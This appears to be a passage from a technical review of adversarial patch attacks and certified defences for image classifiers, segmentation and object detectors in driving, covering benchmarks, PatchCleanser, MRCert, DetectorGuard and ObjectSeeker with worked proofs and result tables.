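| Method | Input | AP | FPR95 | F1 for regions | VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | single frames | 10.4% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 52.1% |
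| EAM | single frames | 7.3% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| M2F-Video | video | 60.5% | 27.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| HM2F-Video | video | 54.0% | 53.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |
| CC-SAM2 | video | 57.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 54.2% |

CC-SAM2 had by far the lowest false positive rate but was much worse than the single-frame methods at marking whole obstacles. The other two video methods flickered more than the single-frame ones, so video input alone did not make the output stable. On SOS, another set of short videos, the highest raw score had a VC* of 60.2%, compared with 43.3% for CC-SAM2. CC-SAM2's low false positive rate may therefore come as much from SAM 2's training on millions of masks as from its memory.

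Video methods had a clearer advantage on long recordings. Rai and colleagues assembled 12 videos from China, averaging 1,192 frames each, with unknown objects such as traffic cones, dustbins and tricycles. CC-SAM2 had an FPR95 of 3.9% on these videos, compared with 64.6% for the better of two single-frame methods. But CC-SAM2's AP was only 2.1% and its VC* 8.3%, so even the best method mostly failed to mark these obstacles consistently.

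In a separate experiment on SOS, adding frames lowered CC-SAM2's AP from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect the cause is the low frame rate of about three per second. At that rate, eight frames span more than two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 31 metres. They expect longer clips to help at higher frame rates but did not test this.

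### Unknown objects in three dimensions

Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (October 2026) released *DriveOSS* to test whether a system can find unknown objects and still recognise the known ones. They drove a car with six cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, through 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The 12,661 lidar frames contain about 1.5 million points on unknown objects such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. Apart from some points excluded from scoring, each lidar point belongs to one of 19 known classes or to the class "outlier".

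A method assigns each lidar point a class and an anomaly score. The testers choose the threshold that catches 95% of the outlier points in the validation scenes and keep it for the test scenes. Points that score above it are relabeled as outliers, even if the method had classified them correctly, so the results directly show how much false alarms harm classification.

LIDO, the best method overall, had a mean IoU of 41.0% on the known classes before this step and 23.0% after it. Its IoU for outliers was 1.07%, so for every outlier point it marked correctly, it missed or wrongly marked about 92 other points. Outliers are very rare in these data, averaging about 300 points per test frame, and LIDO's FPR95 was 32.7%.

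The RbA score did not transfer reliably to lidar networks. Combined with the Mask4Former3D network, it had the highest AP in the test, 12.6%, but its FPR95 was 100%. The network ranked some outlier points very highly and others below all the normal points, so it could not catch 95% of the outliers without also flagging every normal point.

Adding camera images to Mask4Former3D raised its mean IoU from 35.0% to 48.4% in scenes without unknown objects. In the test scenes with unknown objects, adding them lowered the mean IoU on the known classes from 31.1% to 28.5% and made all five anomaly scores less accurate. These results are for lidar points in single frames, so they are not comparable with the pixel results above. The benchmark does not yet test memory across frames.

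### Anomaly scores and adversarial patches

No published work appears to test road anomaly scores against adversarial patches. The closest is *AD²* (2026), which tests whether a program can recognise attacked camera images as abnormal without learning what the attacks look like. None of the three attacks it studies (Poltergeist, SNAL and ESIA) uses a printed patch. Nayal and colleagues mention ObsNet, a method that trains on local adversarial attacks, but the results they report for it are on ordinary unknown objects.

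Such attacks would probably work. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that a patch can make a segmentation network mislabel pixels outside the patch, and the anomaly scores described above come from the outputs of similar networks. In the worked example, an attacker could print a pattern on the mattress that raises its membership in the "car" region from 0.10 to 1. The car vote would rise to 0.90 and RbA would fall from −0.22 to −0.85, a value close to the one at the border between road and pavement.

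The opposite attack would lower the road vote on empty asphalt and cause a false alarm, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. A defence that ignored the patch region would prevent this but could also hide a real obstacle there. Comparing the region with text descriptions might make both attacks harder, because the pattern would also have to mislead CLIP, but this too is untested.

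## Proving that a classifier withstands every patch of a given size

Road anomaly scores have no guarantee against patches, but ordinary classifiers can have certified recovery for at least some images. Most of the proofs rely on the fact that a patch cannot influence a prediction made without the pixels it covers.

### Tracking the possible values inside a network

The first certified defence against patches, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020, does not hide any pixels. For one patch position at a time, it calculates the range of values that each number in the network could take. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel inside the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, while a pixel outside keeps its actual value. If the numbers entering a layer lie between l and u, the numbers leaving it lie between c − r and c + r, where

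c = W(u + l)/2 + b and r = |W|(u − l)/2

Here W contains the layer's learned weights, |W| contains their absolute values, and b is a learned offset for each output. Suppose an output is 2p − 3q, where p is an unchanged pixel with value 0.5 and q is a pixel in the patch, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Then c is −0.5 and r is 1.5, so the output lies between −2 and 1.

After the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class's score is higher in every comparison, no patch at this position can change the label. The program repeats the calculation for every other position.

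The ranges are usually much too wide because the calculation ignores that many numbers depend on the same pixel. If two outputs both equal q, their difference is always 0, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, but the results were modest. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide from ten classes, Xiang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.8% against a 5-pixel square, which has only 784 possible positions. On ImageNet, where a patch has many more possible positions, they describe the method as computationally infeasible.

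### Voting over small visible strips

Another way to limit a patch's influence is to base each prediction on a small part of the image. De-randomized Smoothing, a method by Levine and Feizi (2020), classifies one narrow strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. Each strip's prediction counts as one vote, and the method returns the class with the most votes.

The guarantee comes from counting the votes a patch can change. Suppose an image has 224 columns and each strip is 20 columns wide. A strip can start at any column, continuing at the left edge if it runs off the right, so there are 224 votes. A patch 32 columns wide shares at least one column with 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. The other 173 strips contain none of its pixels, so their votes stay the same as on the clean image. At worst, the attacker moves 51 votes from the correct class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead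 by 102. The patch therefore cannot change the label if the correct class leads by more than 102 votes on the clean image. With 165 votes against 45, the worst case is 114 against 96, and the correct class still wins. With 150 against 60, the worst case is 99 against 111, so the label is not guaranteed.

Wider strips contain more of the object, but the patch then overlaps more of them. With strips of 40 columns, the attacker can change 71 votes, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 142 votes.

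The main drawback is low accuracy, since a 20-column strip contains only 9% of the picture. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's method has a clean accuracy of 44.4% and a certified accuracy of 14.0% against a 32-pixel square. Vision transformers work better with missing pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that ViP, a voting method built on a vision transformer, reaches 70.8% clean accuracy and 41.4% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still more than ten points below that of the same kind of network given the whole image.

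### Hiding a patch in an unknown place

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, instead blanks out a small part of the image and leaves the rest visible. Since the patch's location is unknown, the method needs a covering mask set, which is a group of blanking rectangles chosen so that, for every allowed patch, at least one rectangle hides it completely.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

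s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The patch can start in n − p + 1 different columns, and a mask of width m hides every patch that starts in one of s neighbouring columns. So k masks are enough.

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per side, s is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m is 64. The masks start in columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, where the last is moved inwards to end at the edge of the image. The first mask hides patches that start in columns 0 to 32, the second hides those starting in columns 33 to 65, and so on up to column 192, the last possible start. Using the same six positions for the rows gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each of which has four times the area of the patch and covers 8.2% of the image.

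The defender can choose a different k. With k = 2, or two mask positions per side, there are only four masks, but each is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture.

### The two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser uses the masks as follows:

1. It makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it notes the most common label and checks every copy that has a different one. To check a copy, it adds each of the 36 masks in turn as an extra mask. If all 36 results have the same label as the copy, it returns that label.
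3. If no copy passes this check, it returns the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a stop sign fills the picture and a sticker covers columns 100 to 131 and rows 50 to 81. Only the mask that starts in column 99 and row 33 hides the sticker completely. The classifier predicts "stop" with this mask and "speed limit" with the other 35, so a majority vote would be wrong. In step 2, however, the program checks the copy labelled "stop". The sticker is already hidden there, so an extra mask only removes a little more of an ordinary stop sign. If the classifier predicts "stop" all 36 times, the program returns the correct label.

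The attacker could try to make a wrong label pass the same check, for instance by designing the sticker so that the classifier labels one copy "yield". But one of the extra masks hides the sticker, and with that mask in place the classifier outputs "stop". The 36 results are therefore not all the same, so the program rejects "yield".

### Why the method always recovers the label

The proof needs one condition, which the defender checks on the clean image x. Let y be the correct label, F the classifier and M the covering mask set, and write each mask as a grid with 0 where it blanks the image and 1 elsewhere. The condition is

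F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

The classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks. These pairs include each mask paired with itself, so the label must also be correct under each mask alone.

Now let x′ be any allowed patched version of x, and let m* be a mask that hides the patch. The two images differ only under m*, so x′ ⊙ m* and x ⊙ m* are identical. A wrong label would have to come from one of the three steps:

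- **Step 1.** All copies would have to agree on the wrong label. But the copy with m* is identical to a masked clean image, so its label is y.
- **Step 2.** A copy with some mask m and a wrong label would have to pass the check. But the check includes m*, which turns the copy into x ⊙ m ⊙ m*. Its label is y, so the results cannot all be wrong.
- **Step 3.** The most common label would have to be wrong, with no copy passing the check. But the copy with m* then has the label y, which is not the most common one, so step 2 checks it. Every extra mask gives a clean image with two masks, whose label is y. The copy therefore passes, and the program never reaches step 3.

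The argument holds for any patch content, any method of computing the patch and any kind of network F. If an image meets the condition, no adaptive attack can succeed on it with a patch no larger than the defender assumed.

### A proof that consists of an occlusion test

The condition only requires the classifier to recognise patch-free pictures with parts blanked out. The order in which two masks are applied makes no difference to the picture, so 36 masks give 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, and the defender has to classify 666 images. Two masks that don't overlap blank 16.3% of the picture.

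PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet is thus the share of photographs that a vision transformer labels correctly in all 666 versions. This standard is hard to meet for small objects because two masks can lie almost side by side. For example, masks that start in columns 0 and 66 of the same row hide nearly everything in an area 130 pixels wide and 64 high.

The test is easy in another respect, because the masks are plain blocks without the misleading textures of real occluders. The classifier passed every test with 16% of the picture blanked out, but that doesn't prove it would withstand a branch hiding the same amount.

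The condition tests how a network handles occlusion, so training the network on partly blanked pictures can raise certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks this way by default.

### Accuracy and computing time

The table compares methods on ImageNet against a square patch 32 pixels wide, using figures from Xiang and colleagues. PatchGuard and BagCert use networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small area of the image.

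| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms |

The undefended vision transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.8%, so adding PatchCleanser lowers it by only about one point. Part of PatchCleanser's advantage over older methods comes from using a stronger network. But with ResNet, a convolutional network, it still reaches a certified accuracy of 53.0%, twice that of PatchGuard.

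Speed is a bigger problem. A car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres in 672 milliseconds. Xiang and colleagues measured that time on a single graphics card, and several cards could classify the masked copies in parallel. They also suggest defending only some frames of a video.

An attacker can make the program slower still with a sticker that produces many different labels. If the 36 copies of an image all agree, the program stops there, but if they disagree, it may have to classify up to 1,296 copies. The sticker cannot change a certified label, but it can delay it, which may be dangerous in a moving car. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this delay. When two copies disagree, it applies both of their masks at once and eliminates the copy whose label changes. The variant has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy, and its worst-case computing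 time grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

### Larger patches and two patches

If the number of masks stays at 36, a larger patch requires larger masks. For a 64-pixel square patch, each mask is 90 pixels wide and two can blank 32% of the image. For a 112-pixel square patch, each mask is 130 pixels wide and two can blank 65%. The certified accuracies, 46.1% for the smaller patch and 20.5% for the larger, are surprisingly high, because even with the larger patch the classifier recognised a fifth of the photographs in every test, including those with almost two thirds of the picture missing.

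Clean accuracy falls much more slowly. It is still above 80% with 112-pixel squares, because a few wrong labels among the masked copies usually don't change the final answer on a clean image. It drops sharply only when the masks cover most of the picture, reaching 0.1% with a 192-pixel patch, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

A defender who doesn't know the patch size can prepare for a patch up to twice as wide as the real one and lose hardly any clean accuracy.

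The test is much harder to pass with two patches. The program has to try every pair of masks in its first round, since one mask may hide only one of the patches. For the proof, the classifier must give the correct label under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 66,711 images, compared with 666 for one patch. Four masks can also blank a third of the picture. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither of the two recovery methods they compared with their own could certify a single 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. One was PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

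### One round of masking is enough for a warning

Certified detection requires less than certified recovery. The usual method uses only one round of masking and warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image.

An image has certified detection if the classifier labels it correctly under each mask applied alone. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign changes the unmasked label to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the sticker, and under that mask the label is "stop". The labels differ, so the program issues a warning. More images meet this condition than the one for recovery, which involves two masks instead of one. When Xiang and colleagues ran both kinds of defence with the same masks, the highest certified accuracy was 74.3% for detection and about 62% for recovery.

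The weakness is that an attacker can trigger the warning on purpose. At a security checkpoint, a person can then inspect the object, but a driverless car may have nobody available to do so.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* presented HiCert in December 2025. HiCert extends certified detection to images that fail the usual condition. It allows wrong labels under some masks if the classifier's confidence in each of them is below a threshold τ. In return, the program has to warn more often. It warns if any masked copy has a different label from the unmasked image, or has the same label with confidence below τ.

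To prove this, suppose a patch makes the classifier mislabel the unmasked image, and consider the copy in which a mask hides the patch. This copy is identical to a masked clean image, so the attacker cannot influence it. If its label is correct, it differs from the unmasked image's label, and the program warns. If its label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, and the program warns whether or not the two labels match.

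The next table shows the results on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The undefended network has a clean accuracy of 82.5%.

| Method | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly labelled clean images | Correct, certified and no warning on the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
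| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every photograph that the network labels correctly, but it also raises a false alarm on almost half of them. Certified accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detection method, because a program that always warned would certify every image and be useless. The last column is more informative for a system that should normally run without interruption, and the usual method does best on it.

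The extra warnings also catch ordinary mistakes. The share of misclassified clean images that pass without a warning falls from 37.9% to 6.1% at τ = 0.8. When no warning appears, the label is correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the usual method. This improvement might justify many false alarms at a checkpoint with enough staff, but not in a car that brakes at every warning.

### Can one round also recover the label?

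*CertMask*, published in November 2025, attempts to recover the correct label with a single round of masking. It places the masks so that several masks hide each possible patch (six in the main experiments). If all masked copies receive the same label, the program returns it. If the labels differ and one class appears exactly six times, it returns that class, on the assumption that these are the six copies without the patch. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch is 75.5%, more than 13 points above PatchCleanser's.

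This figure needs caution because the paper's four theorems prove only that the masks cover every patch often enough, not that the program then chooses the correct label. It can choose wrongly if, for example, six masks hide the sticker on a stop sign completely and a seventh leaves only a thin edge visible. If that edge is too small to mislead the classifier, seven copies are labelled "stop" and the rest "speed limit". Because no class appears exactly six times, the program returns "speed limit". An attacker could also try to make a second wrong class appear exactly six times. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle such disagreements.

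The reported 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for one-round detection, so it may measure how often the classifier predicts the correct label whichever single mask is applied. That condition guarantees a warning but not recovery. Without the missing proof, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the more reliable figure for recovery.

CertMask's speed advantage is also uncertain. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses smaller masks and needs many more of them. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, its formula gives ⌈3 × 224/16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies of every image. PatchCleanser needs 36 if the predictions for them all agree and 1,296 in the worst case. The CertMask paper gives no running times.

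### Certifying an image that already has a patch

PatchCleanser's proof applies to clean test images, so a car cannot know whether the guarantee covers a sign that already has a sticker.

Running the two-mask test on the incoming picture, with the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label, fails whenever the sticker fools the classifier. The classifier then labels the unmasked picture "speed limit" but labels it "stop" when a mask covers the sticker, so the test finds a disagreement.

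MRCert, published by Zhou and colleagues in October 2026, uses a symmetry to solve the problem. If the camera's picture differs from the clean one only inside a permitted region, then changing only that region can turn it back into the clean picture. So if the program can prove that no further permitted patch on the camera's picture would change its answer, the proof also covers the patch that restores the original pixels under the sticker. The answer must therefore be the same as for the clean picture.

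The program therefore has to handle pictures with two patches, the real sticker and a hypothetical second one. It chooses a label in this order:

1. If the unmasked label stays the same under every pair of masks, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same after adding any two further masks, and returns that label. This is the expected result for a picture with one harmful patch.
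3. Otherwise, it looks for a pair of masks whose label stays the same after adding any two further masks.
4. If it finds none, it returns the unmasked label.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if the classifier also predicts it under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if there is a single mask whose predicted label stays the same when any three further masks are added. Labels from the last two steps never get a certificate.

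A defender may also want to know in advance that every patched copy of an image will receive a certificate. This requires the clean image to keep its label under every combination of four masks, one to hide the patch and three that the certificate requires. PatchCleanser needs the same condition for recovery from two patches.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE and with VOT, a voting method, on clean ImageNet photographs. The last column counts only the images whose patched copies can all be certified too.

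| Patch width | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified, including patched copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

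For a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's certified accuracy is almost 14 points lower than PatchCURE's because its tests use more masks. But MRCert can certify every patched copy of 15.6% of the photographs, while PatchCURE cannot do this for any. This is much easier with fewer classes, and MRCert can do it for 66.7% of the photographs in ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

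They also attacked 500 photographs with real optimised patches. With 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% of the pictures but could not certify any of them. MRCert returned the correct label for only 49.0% and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE is the better choice for a system that has to act on every label. MRCert is more useful if the system can do something safe when there is no certificate, such as slowing down and taking another picture.

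A certificate proves only that the classifier would give the same label to the clean picture, and that label may still be wrong.

Even with the extra masks, the evaluation was no slower than for comparable methods. Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

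### Semidefinite verification

The masking methods use only a classifier's outputs. In November 2026, Nakagawa and colleagues returned to calculating how an attack can affect the inside of the network, but they avoided a separate calculation for every patch position.

They divide the image into small blocks. The attacker may choose k of them and change each by at most ε:

‖x(g) − x*(g)‖₂ ≤ ε G(g)

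Here x*(g) and x(g) are the original and altered pixels of block g, and the double bars with the small 2 mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. G(g) is 1 if the attacker chooses the block and 0 if not. These yes-or-no variables make the problem slow, because the solver has to search through combinations of blocks. The method called Group-Lasso replaces them with a shared budget:

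Σ_g ‖x(g) − x*(g)‖₂ ≤ kε

Suppose k is 1 and ε is 0.1. The real attacker can change one block by 0.1, while the budget also allows a change of 0.05 in each of two blocks. Every real attack stays within the budget, as a valid proof requires.

The network needs a similar simplification. Each neuron outputs the greater of zero and a weighted sum, and this choice is also hard for a solver to handle. The method collects the products of all pairs of neuron values in one large matrix and drops the requirement that the matrix come from a single consistent set of values. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve.

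Replacing the yes-or-no variables with the budget cut the average solution time from 116 seconds to 0.08 seconds on images of digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, with a network of two layers of 20 neurons. In a test on a smaller network, this simplification lost little precision, raising the calculated worst case by an average of 0.34%.

The verification rate of 91% was for digits at their normal size of 28 by 28 pixels, on another network with two layers of 20 neurons, trained to resist attacks. On a larger network with three layers of 100 neurons, the rate was 69%. It was also 69% when the larger network was trained normally, while two older methods reached 84%. The comparison is uneven because the older methods had to prove more, since they allowed changes across the whole image. Each proof also rules out only one chosen wrong label.

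These proofs cover much weaker attacks than the patch threat model allows. The blocks contained four pixels, and the experiment with the 91% rate used an ε of 0.1. Letting an attacker turn all four pixels from black to white would require an ε of 2, twenty times as much. The experiments also did not include convolutional networks, vision transformers or photographs.

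## Proving that an object detector still finds a patched object

PatchCleanser's proof depends on a classifier giving each masked copy a single label, so the program only has to compare labels. A detector returns a list of boxes, and the lists from two masked copies of the same street scene often differ without any attack. One mask may hide a distant pedestrian, while another covers part of a car and shortens its box. A patch can also remove boxes, add false ones or change their classes in the same picture. Certificates for detectors therefore apply to only one object at a time and cover only hiding attacks. If an object has a certificate, no allowed patch can make the system miss it.

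### An alarm for unexplained objects

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented the first such proof. Certified classifiers of the time lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, and a detector built directly from one would have repeated its errors all over the picture. DetectorGuard therefore takes its boxes from an ordinary detector and uses a robust classifier only to check for missing objects:

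1. An ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, returns its boxes.
2. A second network, BagNet, scores overlapping squares of the image for every class. The squares are 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels gives a grid of 48 by 48 cells.
3. The program adds up the scores in every window of 8 by 8 cells. It marks a cell as "object" if the windows that contain it give any object class a high enough total, and then discards the class.
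4. Each box from the detector erases the marks inside it. If a dense cluster of marks remains, the program raises an alarm and returns no boxes. Otherwise, it returns the detector's boxes.

If the detector finds an object that BagNet missed, the program keeps the box. BagNet's many misses therefore do no harm on clean images.

The proof again relies on the patch affecting only a limited number of cells. A 32-pixel patch affects at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1)/8⌉ = 8 cells in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304. Because the program replaces negative scores with zero, an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the scores of those 64 cells to zero. For each patch position, the defender sets the affected cells' scores to zero and checks whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If one always remains, and the detector finds the object in the clean image, the object has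 a certificate, which guarantees that with any allowed patch the system either returns a box covering at least part of the object or raises an alarm.

For example, a sticker on a stop sign may erase the marks around it, but the marks on the rest of the sign can remain. If the sticker makes YOLOv4 miss the sign, the remaining marks set off the alarm. But the program sets no upper limit on the scores, so an attacker could design a patch to cause false alarms.

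### Cutting the image along lines

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed both the second network and the alarm. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blanked out. An ordinary detector then processes these 120 copies and the original.

If a line misses the patch, masking one side of the line produces a copy of the image without the patch. The lines stay the same for every patch size and shape, whereas PatchCleanser needs a covering mask set designed for a given patch size. The defender needs to specify the patch only when calculating certificates. However, each mask also removes everything else on its side of the line.

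The program then has to merge the boxes, since one object may appear in dozens of copies. It discards a box m from a masked copy if a box c of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it:

|m ∩ c| / |m| > τ, with τ = 0.6

where the bars mean area. This measure differs from IoU because it divides by the area of m alone, so a box around half a car counts as a duplicate of a box around the whole car. The program groups the remaining boxes by overlap and replaces each group with one box that encloses it. The output consists of these boxes and all those from the original image.

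### The certificate for one object

Let b* be the true box of an object. The object has a certificate if, for every permitted patch region, there is a masked copy that hides the region completely and in which the detector finds a box m of the correct class with

(τ|m| − |m \ b*|) / |b*| > T

Here |m \ b*| is the part of m outside the object, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. The main experiments use T = 0, so any overlap is enough.

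The patch cannot change m, because the copy contains none of the patch's pixels. If the program keeps m, the object stays in the output, and merging m with other boxes can only enlarge it. If the program discards m, some box c from the original image covers more than τ|m| of it. At most |m \ b*| of that overlap lies outside the object, so c covers more than τ|m| − |m \ b*| of the object. In both cases, the output contains a box of the correct class that covers more than the share T of the object.

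Suppose an image is 620 pixels wide and high, so the lines are 20 pixels apart. A stop sign fills columns 300 to 399 and rows 200 to 299, an area of 10,000 pixels. A sticker 30 pixels wide covers columns 310 to 339. One copy of the image is blank to the left of the line at column 340, which hides the sticker but leaves the right-hand 60 columns of the sign visible. If the detector draws a "stop sign" box exactly around those columns, |m| is 6,000 and none of it lies outside the sign. The formula gives 0.6 × 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.36, so whatever is printed on the sticker, the output contains a "stop sign" box that covers more than 36% of the sign.

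If the sticker is instead at the centre, covering columns 335 to 364 and rows 235 to 264, the nearest lines that miss it are the vertical ones at columns 320 and 380 and the horizontal ones at rows 220 and 280. Every copy without the sticker therefore shows at most a strip of the sign 20 pixels wide, so the mask hides at least 80% of the sign to remove a sticker that covers 9%. If the detector cannot recognise a stop sign from any of these strips, there is no certificate for this position. The sign then has no certificate against an attacker who can put the sticker anywhere, because that attacker can choose the centre.

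A sticker on a wall well to the left of the sign is much easier to handle, because at least one line runs between them. The copy with the left side blanked out shows the whole sign without the sticker.

### Certified recall in 2022

Certified recall is the share of annotated objects that have a certificate. Xiang and colleagues measured it for both systems with the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. A patch counts as far from an object if the gap between them exceeds 10% of the image's width or height, and as on the object if any of the patch's pixels lie inside the object's box. The undefended detector has a clean AP of 94.3% on VOC (photographs with 20 object classes), 70.3% on COCO and 93.2% on KITTI (driving images).

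| Test set | System | Clean AP | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
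| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The testers set the confidence threshold so that each system found 80% of the objects in clean images, or 60% on COCO. ObjectSeeker's 82.3% on KITTI can exceed 80% because a certificate requires only some overlap with the object, while a clean detection requires an IoU of 0.5.

The last column matters most if the attacker can choose the patch's position freely, because certified recall was the same against patches anywhere in the image as against patches on the object. On KITTI, only about one object in ten is certified against patches anywhere in the image. Some of the failures are unavoidable, since 47.2% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which can hide many of them completely. But only 9.7% of the objects in VOC are that small, so most of the missing certificates there have other causes. One is that the mask can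 cover most of the object, as in the example of the stop sign with a sticker at its centre.

Enlarging the patch, even to 10% of the image, barely reduced certified recall when the patch was far from the object or near it, but did reduce it when the patch was on the object. A stricter T had a similar effect. Averaged over different values of T, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for patches far from the object and 4.35% for patches on it.

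DetectorGuard's weak point was BagNet. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, certified recall for distant patches rose only from 24.6% to 28.6% in their own test on VOC, which used a slightly smaller patch.

DetectorGuard needs much less computation, though. With YOLOv4 and two graphics cards, it took 54 milliseconds per VOC image, about as long as YOLOv4 alone. ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds on one card, even with only ten lines in each direction. Xiang and colleagues reduced this to 40 milliseconds by using eight cards and halving the image width, with almost no loss of certified recall.

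### Invented objects, wrong classes and several patches

Neither certificate limits the number of false boxes. ObjectSeeker may even make appearing attacks easier, because the patch is visible in many of the 120 copies and a false box from any of them can reach the output. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a robust classifier and deleting those it labels "background", but this defence is empirical and has no proof.

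Protection against altering attacks is incomplete. DetectorGuard ignores classes when it compares boxes with marks, so a "speed limit" box on a stop sign matches the marks and prevents an alarm. ObjectSeeker guarantees a box with the correct class, but the output may also contain a "speed limit" box in the same place, and the car's software would have to choose between them.

The guaranteed box can also be far too large. If an attacker makes the detector return a "stop sign" box as big as the whole image, ObjectSeeker discards the smaller boxes as duplicates. The certificate still holds, since the huge box covers the sign, but the car can no longer locate the sign. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5. It certifies 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against distant patches.

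Both systems can in principle handle two patches, but there are too many possible pairs of patch positions to check them all in practice. For ObjectSeeker, the researchers combined masks in pairs and tested two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 VOC images. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. The researchers checked one in 2,500 of the possible position pairs, so these figures are estimates and do not prove that any object is safe from two patches.

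### Certificates since ObjectSeeker

No patch certificate for object detectors from 2025 or 2026 appears to go beyond ObjectSeeker's. The newer methods HiCert, CertMask and MRCert all apply to classifiers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, some defences without proofs achieved a higher AP than ObjectSeeker against an actual attack.

*PatchDEMUX*, from 2025, does limit invented objects, but it names the classes in an image without locating them. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. If the answer "no dog" has a certificate, no allowed patch can make it report a dog. To calculate the worst case, the defender counts every uncertified class as an error, either missed if it is present or invented if it is absent. On COCO, the certified AP is 44.9%. The clean AP is 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended model.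 These AP values are for lists of classes, so they are not comparable with those for boxes. The method would also not protect every pedestrian at a crossing, because "person" is still the correct answer if a patch hides one of two people.

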